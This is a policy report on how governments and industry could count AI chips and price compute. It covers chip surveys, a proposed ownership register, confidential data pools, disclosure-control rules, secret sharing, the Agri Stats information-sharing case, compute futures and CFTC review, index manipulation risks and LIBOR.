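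The department's main finding, published in January 2022, was that the median buyer's inventory of chips had fallen from about 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than 5 days' in 2021. Closing a foreign chip plant for even a few weeks could therefore stop an American factory. Each buyer knew its own inventory, but only a survey could show that low inventories were so common.

Suppliers were more reluctant. Chip makers were asked to name their largest customers for each product, and companies and officials in Taiwan and South Korea objected that this would expose trade secrets. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix eventually answered but withheld details about individual customers. A count of AI chips would need those details, because TSMC's packaging orders and the memory makers' contracts show who will get the next year's chips. Suppliers would probably resist a similar request today unless they trusted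 whoever held the answers.

Since then, the United States has mostly relied on companies to report voluntarily. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department relaunched its Semiconductor Alert Mechanism to find out where chip supplies were being interrupted, as Nextgov's *Commerce updates semiconductor supply chain alert system* reported. The mechanism is essentially an e-mail address where companies can report current or possible disruptions anywhere in the world, and officials promise to protect confidential information as far as the law allows, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Updates Semiconductor Alert Mechanism*. The *Supply Chain Mapping and Monitoring Act*, introduced in the U.S. Congress in February 2023, would have created an office to monitor supply chains, but it too relied on voluntary information, and it never became law.

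An alert system can be useful in an emergency, but it can't measure supply. Buyers who are short of chips have a good reason to write, since the government might help, but suppliers who expect to miss deliveries might lose customers by saying so. If nobody writes, officials can't tell whether there are no problems or companies just haven't bothered to report them.

### Can governments foresee a shortage?

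The EU had a more ambitious plan, meant to anticipate the next shortage. Under the Chips Act that the Commission proposed in 2022, member states would track "early warning indicators" such as delivery times and factory utilisation, and the Commission would collect companies' forecasts of their own demand.

Stiftung Neue Verantwortung argued that this wouldn't work. Governments neither make chips nor buy many of them, so they depend on companies for data, and the proposal gave chip makers little reason to share any. Companies in that position tend not to share, as the low number of chip makers among the American respondents shows. Officials would also have to interpret the data, and the Commission expected to need only nine extra full-time staff for the entire act. Prediction is hard even for specialists. Professional analysts' one-year forecasts of the chip market missed by about 6% on average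 between 2014 and 2021, and all of them expected growth in 2015, when the market shrank. An official who did foresee a shortage could do little about it, because only companies can redesign a product or build up stocks. The think tank wanted companies to do the monitoring and governments only to keep a long-term map of who depends on whom.

Most of this argument is convincing against official forecasts but much less so against official counts. The Commerce Department's finding that inventories had fallen below five days was useful even though it wasn't a forecast. Companies would also struggle to produce these counts themselves. During a shortage, a buyer may order the same chips from several suppliers and cancel the extra orders later, so each supplier sees more demand than exists. Finding the duplicates requires seeing many companies' orders at once, and competition law limits how much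 of that information rivals can exchange. A public office could collect the information, publish the total, and leave the forecasting to others.

AI chips are also easier to track than the microcontrollers in cars and washing machines that the think tank had in mind. A handful of designers, three memory makers and one dominant packaging company account for most of the supply, so a small team of specialists could probably monitor them. The objection about access to data still applies, especially in Europe, because the EU has little power over companies in Taiwan and South Korea. The United States at least has jurisdiction over Nvidia and the other large designers.

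The version of the Chips Act that the EU adopted in 2023 moved some way towards the think tank's position. It starts with a strategic map of the industry, and information requests are voluntary in normal times. The Commission can compel answers only once the EU has formally declared a chip crisis. This is probably too late to help much, because a wafer takes months to become a finished chip. A regular survey in calm years would also show normal inventory levels. The Commission opened a consultation on revising the act in September 2025.

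### A register of chip owners

All of these schemes collect totals. Some researchers who want enforceable limits on AI training have proposed a register that would follow each AI chip from the factory to the scrapyard, much as governments register cars. An international non-profit organisation could run it, and the procedure would go roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identifier and sends it to the register. Most chips already have serial numbers. A secret cryptographic key built into the chip would make the identifier much harder to forge.
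2. When somebody sells the chip, the buyer and the seller both confirm the transfer, for example within seven days. The buyer's confirmation matters most, because otherwise a seller could claim to have sold chips that it still had. The register also checks who really controls the buyer, in case it's a shell company.
3. When a cloud company rents out chips, it records the tenant. Small, short rentals need only enough detail for a later investigation.
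4. When a chip breaks or disappears, or its owner destroys it, the owner reports this. A large batch of such reports leads to an inspection.

Chips sold in small numbers to low-risk buyers, such as gamers, would leave the register but return if a large AI company bought them.

A company answering an annual survey can misreport, by mistake or deliberately, only once a year. A register would require an entry for every sale, which is far more work, but the buyer and seller, who have different interests, would have to agree on each entry. A register would also allow a material balance of individual chips. If a manufacturer registered 100,000 chips, current owners confirmed 92,000 and former owners reported 3,000 as scrapped, inspectors would have 5,000 serial numbers to look for and the name of the last known owner of each.

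Owners need a reason to keep their entries up to date. One suggestion is a refundable deposit of 5% of the chip's price, which the register would pay back in five yearly instalments to whoever owns the chip at the time. On a $36,000 chip, the deposit would be $1,800 and each instalment $360. Inspectors would check entries at random, and owners with false entries would lose part of the deposit. This probably wouldn't deter much serious smuggling, because a smuggler might well accept losing $1,800. The deposit's main value may be in helping to detect smuggling, since inspectors could start with a shipment that had, say, a thousand unclaimed instalments.

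The proposal would make the whole register public by default, which seems unwise. A public list of where every advanced chip is would help thieves and saboteurs, and the fight over the EU's confidentiality clause suggests that companies would lobby hard against it. Instead, inspectors could see individual entries while the public got totals by country, chip model and large owner, which would be enough to answer most questions people have about AI compute.

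A register would also start incomplete, because manufacturers have already sold millions of unregistered chips, but at the recent growth rate those chips would fall to about 6% of the total within three years. Manufacturers that refused to take part would leave a gap that is harder to close. Huawei, for example, would have little reason to send its serial numbers to a body the United States had helped set up, so the register would need outside estimates for much of China's own production.

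## Pooling confidential figures from rival companies and countries

A company that won't send its figures to a foreign register may still agree to add them to a total that hides each company's share. Rival chip makers have done this since the 1980s, and governments do something similar for oil and grain. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, buys much of its data on chip factories from firms that already collect it.

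| Pool | Founding problem | Coverage | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), 1986 | Chip makers knew their own sales but not the market's | 49 member companies, plus estimates for others | Five to six weeks |
| Joint Organisations Data Initiative (JODI), 2001 | Energy ministers thought poor data made oil prices more volatile | Over 90% of the world oil market | About seven weeks |
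| Agricultural Market Information System (AMIS), 2011 | Food prices jumped in 2007–08 and again in 2010 | Most of the world's wheat, maize, rice and soybeans | Ten market reports a year |
| OECD Semiconductor Production Database | Governments lacked comparable data on where companies make chips | 1,433 factories | Some inputs over a year old |

### Chip makers' sales and factories

WSTS gives each member that submits its revenue on time a report on the whole market, split into more than 150 products and four regions, according to its *Basic Principles of Data Collection and Report Generation*. Because members compete with each other, they send their figures to outside firms with the qualifications of public accountants. WSTS's *General Principles* lists three of these firms, one of which also combines the regional totals. WSTS never receives any single company's revenue, according to its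 *Information Management*. Companies outside the industry can subscribe through national trade associations.

The delay is fairly short. YCharts' *Worldwide Semiconductor Billings* had the March 2026 figures by May 8.

The main weakness is that members can leave. AMD pulled out of WSTS in late 2011 and Intel soon afterwards, and both said that membership was no longer of value to them. Intel alone made about a sixth of the world's chip sales. Semico Research's *Intel Leaves WSTS* counted six large companies outside the scheme, including Qualcomm and Apple, with over a quarter of the industry's revenue between them. WSTS fills such gaps with estimates, so its total looks complete even when much of it is guesswork. Semico wasn't very worried, because it had its own data on the missing companies, but it expected smaller research firms to struggle. Firms that sell private estimates may gain when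 a shared source gets worse.

SICAS, a sister programme for factory capacity, ended after TSMC, its smaller Taiwanese rival UMC and the memory maker Nanya left in 2011. The US industry association ended the quarterly report the next year. EE Times' *SIA pulls plug on fab capacity report* (2012) quotes an estimate that coverage had fallen from 88% of world capacity in the 1990s to 57%. TSMC considered its capacity for each type of technology a trade secret. UMC left because it would have been the only Taiwanese contract manufacturer in the survey, with no others' figures to pool with its own.

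The departures also made the remaining figures in most categories useless for comparison with earlier quarters, as Design & Reuse's *IC capacity utilization declined in 3Q 2011* (2011) noted. An analyst writing for SemiWiki later tried to estimate what share of their capacity the world's chip factories were using in 2014. TSMC and UMC were running at over 100% of stated capacity and American factories at about 70%, so the analyst assumed the global figure was somewhere in between.

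### Countries' oil and grain

Governments supply JODI's data. Six international organisations started it, including the International Energy Agency, which represents consuming countries, and OPEC, which represents exporters. Each country fills in the same short monthly questionnaire on production, trade, refining, demand and stocks, and usually sends it to an organisation it already belongs to. This is useful because Saudi Arabia, for example, doesn't have to report to an organisation that represents its customers.

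JODI publishes the results by country, so it keeps companies' figures secret only to the extent that national governments do. One state company produces nearly all of Saudi Arabia's oil, so the government publishes the national figure even though it is in effect that company's figure.

JODI can't compel countries to answer, and some leave questions blank or answer late. It colour-codes the figures in its database by how well they match other sources, so readers can see which are doubtful. Data on oil stocks are a particular problem because China doesn't publish them regularly.

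AMIS has the same problem with grain. The G20 countries created it after governments banned exports and panic-bought during the 2007–08 price spike, partly because they didn't know how much food others had. Its secretariat publishes its own estimates next to those of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) and the International Grains Council, so readers can see where they disagree. But agreement between them is weak evidence of accuracy if all three rely on the same national figures. In 2018 China revised a decade of harvest data, and USDA more than tripled its estimate of Chinese maize stocks, from about 58 million tonnes to over 200 million, which nearly doubled its estimate of world stocks.

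Estimates of China's AI chip production could change just as suddenly. AMIS couldn't have prevented the maize revision, but its side-by-side tables are worth copying. It also has a forum where senior officials can meet quickly when prices look dangerous, so they can act on the data.

### The OECD's chip database

The OECD began its chip work to help countries make the supply chain more resilient (Samek and Silva, 2024, *Speaking the same chip language*). It first needed common definitions, so the OECD's *Chips, nodes and wafers* sorts chips into logic, memory, analog and others, and classifies factories by technology and capacity. *The chip landscape*, the OECD's first analysis of the resulting database, covers 1,326 factories in production, 53 under construction and 54 planned.

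Most of the data comes from two commercial providers, the trade association SEMI and the research firm TechInsights. Their contracts forbid the OECD to reveal individual companies' figures, so it publishes totals by country or region. The OECD's principles put trust and the availability of data ahead of detail, which is sensible for a body without legal powers, but mistakes in the providers' data carry over into the totals.

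Those mistakes can be large. Samsung's website lists eleven generations of logic chip that its contract-manufacturing business makes. SEMI lists five and TechInsights lists eight, and only two appear on all three lists. The OECD thinks the data probably underestimates China's capacity, because Chinese companies have little incentive to be open about it. The OECD gives no error ranges because many of the inputs are the data providers' educated guesses.

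For AI, the database's biggest gap is that it stops at the finished wafer and doesn't cover packaging, which is a much better guide to AI chip output. The wafer figures also need converting, because the OECD counts capacity in 8-inch equivalents. The 12-inch wafers used for leading AI chips have 2.25 times the area, so each counts as 2.25 wafers.

### When a total gives a company away

Disclosure control is the set of rules that stop a published total from revealing one company's figures. Removing names isn't enough, because if only two companies contribute to a total, each can subtract its own figure to get the other's.

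With more contributors, statistical offices often use the p-percent rule. They withhold a total $T$ if

$$T - x_1 - x_2 < \frac{p}{100}\,x_1$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the largest and second-largest contributions. The second-largest company is in the best position to work out the largest one's figure. It subtracts its own from the total, and what's left is the largest company's figure plus the smaller companies' contributions. Only those smaller contributions hide the exact number.

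Suppose three companies sell 85, 8 and 7 units, and $p$ is 10. The total minus the two largest contributions is 7, which is less than 10% of 85 (8.5), so the office can't publish the total. If it did, the second company could subtract its own 8 from 100 and learn that the largest had sold at most 92, only 8% more than the true number. With sales of 60, 25 and 15, the total would also be 100, but the office could publish it, because 15 is well above 10% of 60 (6).

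Withholding a confidential figure may not be enough to keep it secret. If an office publishes a world total of 300 and figures of 120 and 80 for two of three regions, anyone can work out that the third is 100. The office has to withhold a second region's figure as well, even if that figure would have been harmless by itself.

Some of the most useful totals for AI compute would easily pass the rule. Epoch AI estimates that Google, the largest owner, has around 5 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents. The second-largest owner can't have more than that, so the remaining owners have at least 10 million, twenty times what the rule requires. Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, but their total would pass if the smallest made at least a tenth as much as the largest. A total for advanced packaging would probably fail because TSMC does so much of it.

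An office has few good options when one company dominates. It could combine advanced packaging with all other chip packaging, but the total would be of little use to anyone interested in AI. It could publish a wide range. It could ask the company for permission, but the company could then withdraw the figure whenever it became embarrassing. Legislators could decide that the figure doesn't deserve protection, as they have for the capacity of American power plants. Removing protection seems best for annual totals from companies as dominant as Nvidia and TSMC, although the United States has much less power over TSMC.

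### Cattle prices and the 3/70/20 rule

Four meatpackers buy about 85% of the cattle that American farmers fatten for slaughter. Packers used to report prices to USDA voluntarily, but farmers complained that the reports missed more and more of the trade as packers merged and bought cattle under private contracts. The Livestock Mandatory Reporting Act of 1999 required large packers to report prices, quantities and terms for cattle, pigs and sheep. Packers began reporting under the law in April 2001, and had to report some purchases twice a day.

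USDA's first confidentiality rule required at least three packers in every report, none with more than 60% of the volume. This blocked so many reports that USDA replaced it within months. The new rule, known as 3/70/20, looks at the most recent 60 days:

- At least three companies must have contributed at least half of the time.
- No company may have supplied more than 70% of the data.
- No company may have been the only contributor more than 20% of the time.

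A daily report can therefore cover only one packer's purchases, provided this doesn't happen too often. Readers can't tell which reports do, so they can't be sure whose prices they're seeing.

In some cases 3/70/20 protects packers less than the p-percent rule would. If three packers account for 69%, 29% and 2% of the volume, a report can pass even though the second packer could estimate the first one's purchases to within 3%. This weaker protection seems acceptable in exchange for reports that farmers can use the same day. Some areas, such as Colorado, a well-known example, still have too few packers for regular reports. The law also needs periodic renewal, and it lapsed for about a year from 2005. The reports also stopped during the government shutdown of October 2013.

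The 60-day window would suit daily chip rental prices better than quarterly chip counts, because it would contain at most one count. A rule for counts would need a window of perhaps two years.

### Adding numbers that nobody sees

Members of WSTS have to trust its accountants with their figures. With secret sharing, a cryptographic method, the members could calculate a total without showing those figures to anyone.

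Suppose companies A, B and C have sold 50, 30 and 20 thousand chips. Each company splits its number into three parts. It picks two parts at random and sets the third so that all three add up to its number. The arithmetic wraps round at 1,000, as a clock does at 12, so 1,050 counts as 50. Each company keeps one part and sends one of the other two to each rival.

| | Part for A | Part for B | Part for C |
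|---|---|---|---|
| A's 50 | 310 | 620 | 120 |
| B's 30 | 400 | 75 | 555 |
| C's 20 | 9 | 880 | 131 |
| Sum, after wrapping round | 719 | 575 | 806 |

Each company adds up its column and announces only the sum. The three sums add up to 2,100, which wraps round to 100, the correct total in thousands. A has seen one part of B's number and one of C's, but these look random, and A learns nothing from them about either company's sales.

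The published total still reveals some information about the inputs. A can subtract its own 50 to learn that B and C sold 50 between them, and if B and C share their numbers, they can work out A's. With sales of 85, 8 and 7, the total would reveal the largest company's approximate sales even if secret sharing hid every input, so the p-percent test is still necessary. The method doesn't work between two parties. If the United States and China used it to total their AI chips, each could find the other's number by subtraction.

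The Boston Women's Workforce Council, a partnership between the mayor's office and local employers, used a version of this method to measure the gap between men's and women's pay. Employers didn't want to hand over sensitive payroll data, so researchers at Boston University built a web page that added a random number to each entry before it left the employer's computer. The university received the disguised entries, and the council received the random numbers in encrypted form. Subtracting the sum of the random numbers from the sum of the disguised entries gave the true total, but neither organisation could read an employer's figures without the other's help. In the 2016 study, 69 employers with about 112,600 employees took part. Women earned about 77 cents for every dollar men earned.

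Secret sharing can't prove that the inputs are true. Software can reject impossible entries before disguising them, but if an employer enters a plausible wrong number, nobody can find it later by checking individual submissions. Boston's employers had little reason to lie, since nobody would see their individual results. A memory maker that wanted buyers to think supply was tight would have more reason to lie, and only an audit of its records could catch the lie.

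### Agri Stats and the danger to customers

Pooling figures can harm the contributors' customers even if each contributor's secrets are kept. If sellers can see each other's prices and output, a company may decide against cutting its price to win customers because it knows its rivals will notice and respond. American courts treat agreements to fix prices as illegal in themselves, but they usually judge exchanges of information by their effects, under the "rule of reason", because companies can have good reasons to compare themselves with others.

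The most important recent case concerns Agri Stats, an Indiana company that collected data from competing meat processors and sold them reports. The participating processors accounted for more than 90% of US sales of broiler chicken, 80% of pork and 90% of turkey, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* (2026). The Justice Department sued Agri Stats in 2023, and six states joined the lawsuit.

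The complaint, reprinted in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), alleges that Agri Stats took data directly from processors' accounting systems, audited it and sent back reports on prices, costs and production, often within a week. Processors had to contribute complete data to receive the reports. WSTS has a similar rule, but Agri Stats refused to sell the same information to supermarkets, restaurants, farmers or workers. In 2009, one chicken company's chief executive told investors that the reports showed nobody was "going to ramp up", so it made no sense for his company to do so.

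The weekly sales reports showed a processor how its price for a product, such as a particular pack of chicken breasts, compared with the national average, how it ranked among its rivals, and how much more it could earn by charging the average. If it ranked among the cheapest, it knew customers would have trouble finding a better offer. Some product categories had only two participants, so even a simple average could reveal the other's price.

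The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) gives the statistical evidence from the government's expert, the economist Marc Rysman. He found that processors were nearly twice as likely to raise prices on products that Agri Stats marked as cheap as to lower them on products it marked as expensive. He also estimated that pork prices fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6% after processors stopped taking part. This is strong evidence if it's right, but it wasn't tested at trial, and the price drops are the highest estimates. Agri Stats also paused those reports in late 2019, a few months before the pandemic closed restaurants and meat plants. Rysman adjusted for other influences on prices, but that must have been difficult for this period.

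Agri Stats denies the allegations, according to RFD-TV's *Agri Stats and the Future of Agricultural Data Sharing*. Its president told Transport Topics (2026) that it had been "instrumental in the efficiency improvements in the chicken industry". This defence has some merit, since the Justice Department accepts that less efficient companies can learn from such data. But the department adds that companies have less reason to innovate if rivals can quickly copy them. Efficiency is a much better justification for comparing feed costs than for comparing last week's prices.

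In February 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the government's case before trial because "numerous fact issues remain", according to MLex's *Agri Stats' motion for summary judgment in US DOJ information-sharing suit denied* (2026). The two sides announced a settlement in May, less than two weeks before trial was due. Agri Stats has had to follow the terms since May 18, under a court order that took effect before the settlement's final approval. The states' agreement, published by the Minnesota Attorney General, adds a payment of only $350,000.

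The settlement leaves open whether exchanging information through Agri Stats is itself unlawful. In July 2026 another court, in Illinois, ruled for turkey producers on that question but sent the claim that they had fixed prices to trial, according to A&O Shearman's *Federal Judge Rules On Summary Judgment* (2026). Separate settlements in the turkey litigation, worth about $90 million, won final approval in November, according to PYMNTS's *Turkey Buyers Secure Final Approval of $90M Price-Fixing Settlements* (2026).

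### Safeguards for a compute pool

The settlement with the Justice Department is a useful list of what made the old reports dangerous.

| | Earlier reports | Under the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Age of data | 6–13 days (weekly) or 30–60 days (monthly) | At least 45 days on average, and 90 days for production decisions |
| Detail | Often single companies or plants | Mostly industry averages, or averages by quartile |
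| Contributors | Sometimes only two | At least three, none above 70%, for statistics covering half the market or more |
| Participants' names | Usually listed | Withheld |
| Access | Processors only | Most reports on sale to anyone, on fair terms |
| Sales prices | Compared product by product | No more sales reports |

An Agri Stats subsidiary may continue to sell its less detailed price reports, which buyers could always get. It may add a product category only if customers other than meat processors have asked for it. At least five processors must contribute, and none may have more than half of the sales. A monitor selected by the government and paid by Agri Stats will check compliance for up to seven years.

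No set of numerical thresholds guarantees that an exchange of data is legal. US guidance from the 1990s described a "safety zone" for surveys run by a third party, with data over three months old and at least five contributors, none accounting for more than 25% of any statistic. The government withdrew that guidance in 2023. A pool of compute data would therefore be safer under a law that defined what it could collect and publish.

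Opening the data to buyers may not be enough. Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, argues in Agri-Pulse's *Proposed settlement would limit Agri Stats reporting* that the settlement gives processors a reason to share more data publicly, where its restrictions don't apply. Evidence from Denmark gives this worry some support. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began publishing individual suppliers' prices for ready-mixed concrete to help buyers. Prices rose by 15–20% within a year, and the economists Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard concluded that publication had probably helped the suppliers coordinate. The Danish data was public, but it was recent and named companies.

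The danger of collusion is most serious for high-bandwidth memory. All three of its makers took part in a cartel for ordinary computer memory around 2000. Samsung and Hynix (now SK Hynix) pleaded guilty in the United States, and Micron avoided prosecution by cooperating. Buyers would like to know how much memory capacity each company plans to add next year, but a memory maker could use the same information to decide not to add any. A statistics office could collect these plans in confidence and publish only the industry's past output.

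The world's stock of AI chips grows 2.6-fold a year, or about 12% in 45 days, so figures published after a 45-day wait are already out of date. This is acceptable for a quarterly total, because existing estimates are off by much more than 12%. The delay would be a bigger problem for a buyer negotiating this week's rental price.

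## Building a public price for compute

A buyer in that position needs a price index that contracts can refer to. A price index is a reference price calculated from transactions or quotes by a stated method. Oil and grain have long had such indexes. Several companies now publish them for AI chips, and in 2026 two large American exchange companies, CME Group and Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), announced plans for futures based on them.

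A rental price would also help people who count chips. The economist Federico Bandi estimates that the AI compute installed at the end of 2025 provides services worth $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, cites this estimate in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026). If the compute Bandi valued is about equal to the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counts, each one provides services worth $2.43 to $7.35 an hour. A reliable rental price would narrow that range considerably.

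### From a rental to an index

An index publisher first has to define the unit. "One hour of an H100" isn't precise enough, because the same chip is worth more in a large cluster with a fast network than in a single server, and the rent may or may not include storage and support. Chips also age. According to CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026), the exchange planned to list monthly contracts for 36 months ahead, starting in October 2026. The last of these would have settled in September 2029 on the rent of an H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. Fewer people will probably rent H100s by then, and an index based on few rentals is easier to distort.

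Next, the publisher collects prices. Cloud companies post prices on their websites, but large customers usually negotiate lower ones. Completed transactions show what customers paid, but most buyers and sellers keep them private. Prices also depend on the terms. On-demand customers pay by the hour and can leave at any time, while customers who reserve chips for months or years get a discount.

Combining these rentals requires adjustments. Say one customer pays $2.50 an hour on demand in Virginia, another pays $2.00 there under a one-year contract, and a third pays $2.75 on demand in Singapore. If a one-year commitment normally gets a 20% discount and chips in Singapore normally cost 10% more, all three rentals are equivalent to $2.50 on demand in Virginia. But if the normal discount is 30%, the one-year contract is equivalent to $2.86. The publisher's assumption about discounts could easily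 affect the published price more than any one customer's price does.

The publisher then has to weight the prices. If contributor $i$ has an adjusted price $p_i$ and a weight $w_i$, and the weights add up to one, a simple index is

$$I = \sum_i w_i \, p_i$$

An index weighted by rental volume reflects what most customers pay, but it gives the largest provider the most influence. Weighting providers equally limits that influence but counts a tiny provider as much as a huge one. The publisher needs a rule for outliers, because a typing error or a one-day promotion could distort the index. It also has to publish the index at a fixed time and explain how it will correct mistakes.

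Silicon Data and Ornn, the firms behind the best-known planned futures, differ mainly in the data they collect. Markets Media's *Compute Becomes Currency of the AI Age* reports that Ornn builds its index only from completed, or "printed", transactions. Kutler's *Can't Get Enough 'Compute'?* (2026) reports that Silicon Data's sources include many neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.

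| | Silicon Data | Ornn |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Separate indexes for the A100, H100 and B200 | Several major types |
| Sources | Neoclouds and Compute Exchange, a sister company | Completed transactions |
| Type of rental | On-demand | Spot (for immediate use) |
| Partner for futures | CME | ICE and Architect Financial Technologies |

Ornn's choice gives better evidence of what customers pay if there are enough transactions. The CFTC believes private agreements account for most of the money in this market, so the deals that reach any index may be a small and unusual sample. Silicon Data measures only on-demand rentals, so it doesn't have to adjust for long contracts, but this also leaves out the contracts that matter most to large AI companies.

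A trader would also want to know how each firm adjusts for location, weights its sources and treats outliers. CME's contract notice gives none of these details and only names Silicon Data's indexes. The timing also needs a precise definition, because CME Group (2026) called the indexes "daily" when it announced the futures, while CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* describes them as "real-time".

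### The futures that missed their launch

A future is a contract to trade something at a fixed price on a later date. CME's contracts would settle in cash. When a contract ended, the losing side would pay the other the difference between the agreed price and the index. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for a month. A start-up that needs 200 H100s in March could buy 200 March contracts at, say, $2.30 per GPU-hour. If the contracts settled at $2.80, the start-up would receive $0.50 × 730 × 200 = $73,000 to help pay its higher rent. A neocloud could sell contracts to protect itself against falling rents.

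This works only if the index follows the rent the company pays, as Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* points out. The start-up would still be $29,200 short if its own rent rose by $0.70.

CME announced its plan on May 12, 2026, and ICE announced its own with Ornn a week later. Architect, a smaller firm, said on May 28 that it would open an exchange for compute futures. In July, ICE added plans for a second index, from the compute exchange NATIVX. That same month, the prediction market Kalshi began publishing forward prices for three Nvidia chips.

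On August 11, CME Group (2026) set October 5 as the launch date for its first two compute futures, on the H100 and the B200, pending regulatory review. Dina (2026) wrote in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* that they would give compute its first public reference price. Silicon Data already had more than 500 clients for its data, but anyone can look up the price of a future, so trading would have made traders' view of rents much more widely available.

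The CFTC published its request for comment ten days later. Larsen, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Great Question. Let's Break It Down*, stress that the request doesn't propose any new rules, and they quote the CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, as a strong supporter of compute derivatives. But the CFTC's preliminary view is that prices form mainly in "opaque bilateral transactions", and that dominant participants may have enough pricing power to manipulate prices or give some customers better deals. Compute may also not yet be standardised or widely traded enough to support futures. The CFTC asks whether it should allow a contract that settles on data it can't observe or verify, and whether anybody has audited the transaction data.

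Bautzer (2026), in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*, reported that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, questioned the CFTC's long review when Kalshi already offered a similar product. The complaint has some merit, because the CFTC regulates Kalshi too. But a weak index poses more risk when more money depends on it, and CME would probably attract much larger trades.

Campbell's *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* reported in September that CME wouldn't have approval in time for an October 5 launch, and the contracts did not launch that day. The CFTC had extended its review of the two contracts to November 9, citing "novel or complex issues" and its open consultation, according to EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026). The CFTC usually allows 45 days to review contracts that an exchange submits for approval,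 and another 45 for difficult cases. Counting from August 11, the second period ends on November 9.

Under that procedure, a contract normally counts as approved when the review period ends, unless the CFTC objects or the exchange agrees to an extension. The press does not seem to have reported a decision by early December. CME would probably have publicized an approval, so a further delay seems more likely, but this is a guess.

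*CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reported that the consultation drew more than 100 responses. Ornn wanted the CFTC to apply existing law flexibly while keeping its protections against manipulation, according to *Ornn AI calls for existing CFTC framework to regulate compute derivatives* (Lai, 2026). The Hyperliquid Policy Center, an advocacy group, asked the CFTC to allow several competing indexes, with published methods and limits on traders' positions.

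Larsen and colleagues had advised companies that responses with transaction data would probably carry more weight. The advice is sensible, but the companies with the most rental data are the index firms and the cloud companies that supply them, and many of these would gain from a decision by the regulator to allow the futures.

### How one provider could move the index

The CFTC asks what would stop a provider from manipulating an index by changing its own posted price. Imagine an index that averages the H100 prices of five providers, each with a weight of 20%. They charge $2.10, $2.20, $2.30, $2.40 and $2.50, so the index is $2.30. One provider raises its price by $0.25, and the index rises by a fifth of that, or $0.05. Somebody who holds 10,000 one-month contracts gains

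$$\$0.05 \times 730 \times 10{,}000 = \$365{,}000$$

CME's planned fees for non-members would take about $68,500 of this. The provider might lose some on-demand customers by posting a higher price, but this would cost it very little if it rents most of its chips under long private contracts. It could also profit by selling futures and then cutting its posted price to lower the index.

One possible solution is to use the median (the middle price). Another is to drop the highest and lowest prices and average the rest. The table shows how much the holder of the 10,000 contracts would gain under each method, depending on which provider raises its price by $0.25.

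| Provider's original price | Average | Median | Average without highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.10 | $365,000 | $365,000 | $365,000 |
| $2.20 | $365,000 | $730,000 | $608,000 |
| $2.30 | $365,000 | $730,000 | $487,000 |
| $2.40 | $365,000 | $0 | $243,000 |
| $2.50 | $365,000 | $0 | $0 |

The median stops the two most expensive providers from moving the index at all, but the providers at $2.20 and $2.30 can move it twice as far as before. If a manipulator could work with any of the five, the median would make things worse. However, the median is much better at limiting big distortions. A provider that raised its price by $5 would move the average by $1, worth $7.3 million to the holder, but would move the median by at most $0.10.

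A median is also harder for any one provider to move when more providers contribute. If 41 providers had prices one cent apart, no single provider could move the median by more than a cent by raising its price.

Capping each provider's weight at 10% would halve the gain under the simple average, to $182,500. But the index would then need at least ten providers, and a company that controlled two of them could get around the cap. Settling the contract on the average of 21 daily values would also help, because raising the price for a single day would then earn the holder only about $17,000. The provider would have to keep its price high for the whole month to produce the full gain.

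An index of completed transactions is harder to manipulate because somebody has to trade. Suppose the index covers 20,000 GPU-hours a day at an average of $2.30. A manipulator who rents another 5,000 hours a day at $2.55 raises the average to $2.35. Over 30 days the rent comes to $382,500, which is more than the gain on the futures. But if the manipulator has a use for the chips, the scheme costs only the extra $0.25 an hour, or $37,500 in total. If the owner of the chips is secretly a partner, the rent just passes from one partner to the other, and the scheme costs almost nothing.

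A provider could also distort the average without changing any prices, by moving its cheapest rentals to a marketplace that the index doesn't cover. The CFTC also asks about this and about providers that refuse to trade while the index publisher is collecting prices.

All of these schemes pay because the futures position is much larger than the rentals behind the index. The 10,000 contracts cover 7.3 million GPU-hours, while the original rentals in the last example total only 600,000 hours a month. An exchange can limit positions, and the CFTC generally expects the limit in a contract's final month to be no more than a quarter of the deliverable supply. If that supply were the 600,000 hours, the limit would be about 205 contracts, and a five-cent move would earn only about $7,500. The start-up with 200 chips could still hedge under that limit, but a company with 10,000 couldn't.

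The true supply is presumably much larger than the rentals an index records. The CFTC asks how to estimate that supply, which is hard to do without a count of the chips available for rent.

### LIBOR and its replacement

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was an index of this kind for interest rates, and contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars depended on it. Each working day, a panel of large banks submitted the rates at which they thought they could borrow from other banks. A bank could submit a rate without having borrowed at it. For much of the 2000s, the dollar panel had 16 members, and the calculation dropped the four highest and four lowest submissions and averaged the other eight.

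Traders at some of these banks held derivatives tied to LIBOR, and they asked the colleagues who submitted the banks' rates to raise or lower them. If a submission stayed among the middle eight, raising it by 0.01 percentage points raised LIBOR by an eighth of that. On derivatives covering $100 billion for three months, this was worth about $312,000. During the financial crisis of 2007–09, some banks also submitted rates that were too low, because a high rate would have suggested that other banks didn't trust them. In June 2012, Barclays agreed to pay American and British authorities about $450 million, and other banks later paid billions more.

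Compute providers could have similar motives. A neocloud that trades futures would gain from moving the index in its favour. One that has borrowed against its chips might keep its posted price high even as actual rents fall, so that its lender doesn't conclude the chips have lost value.

Regulators first tried to repair LIBOR. A subsidiary of ICE took over running it in 2014 and tied it more closely to real transactions. But banks had largely stopped making this kind of loan to each other, so there were few transactions to use. The dollar panel ended in June 2023.

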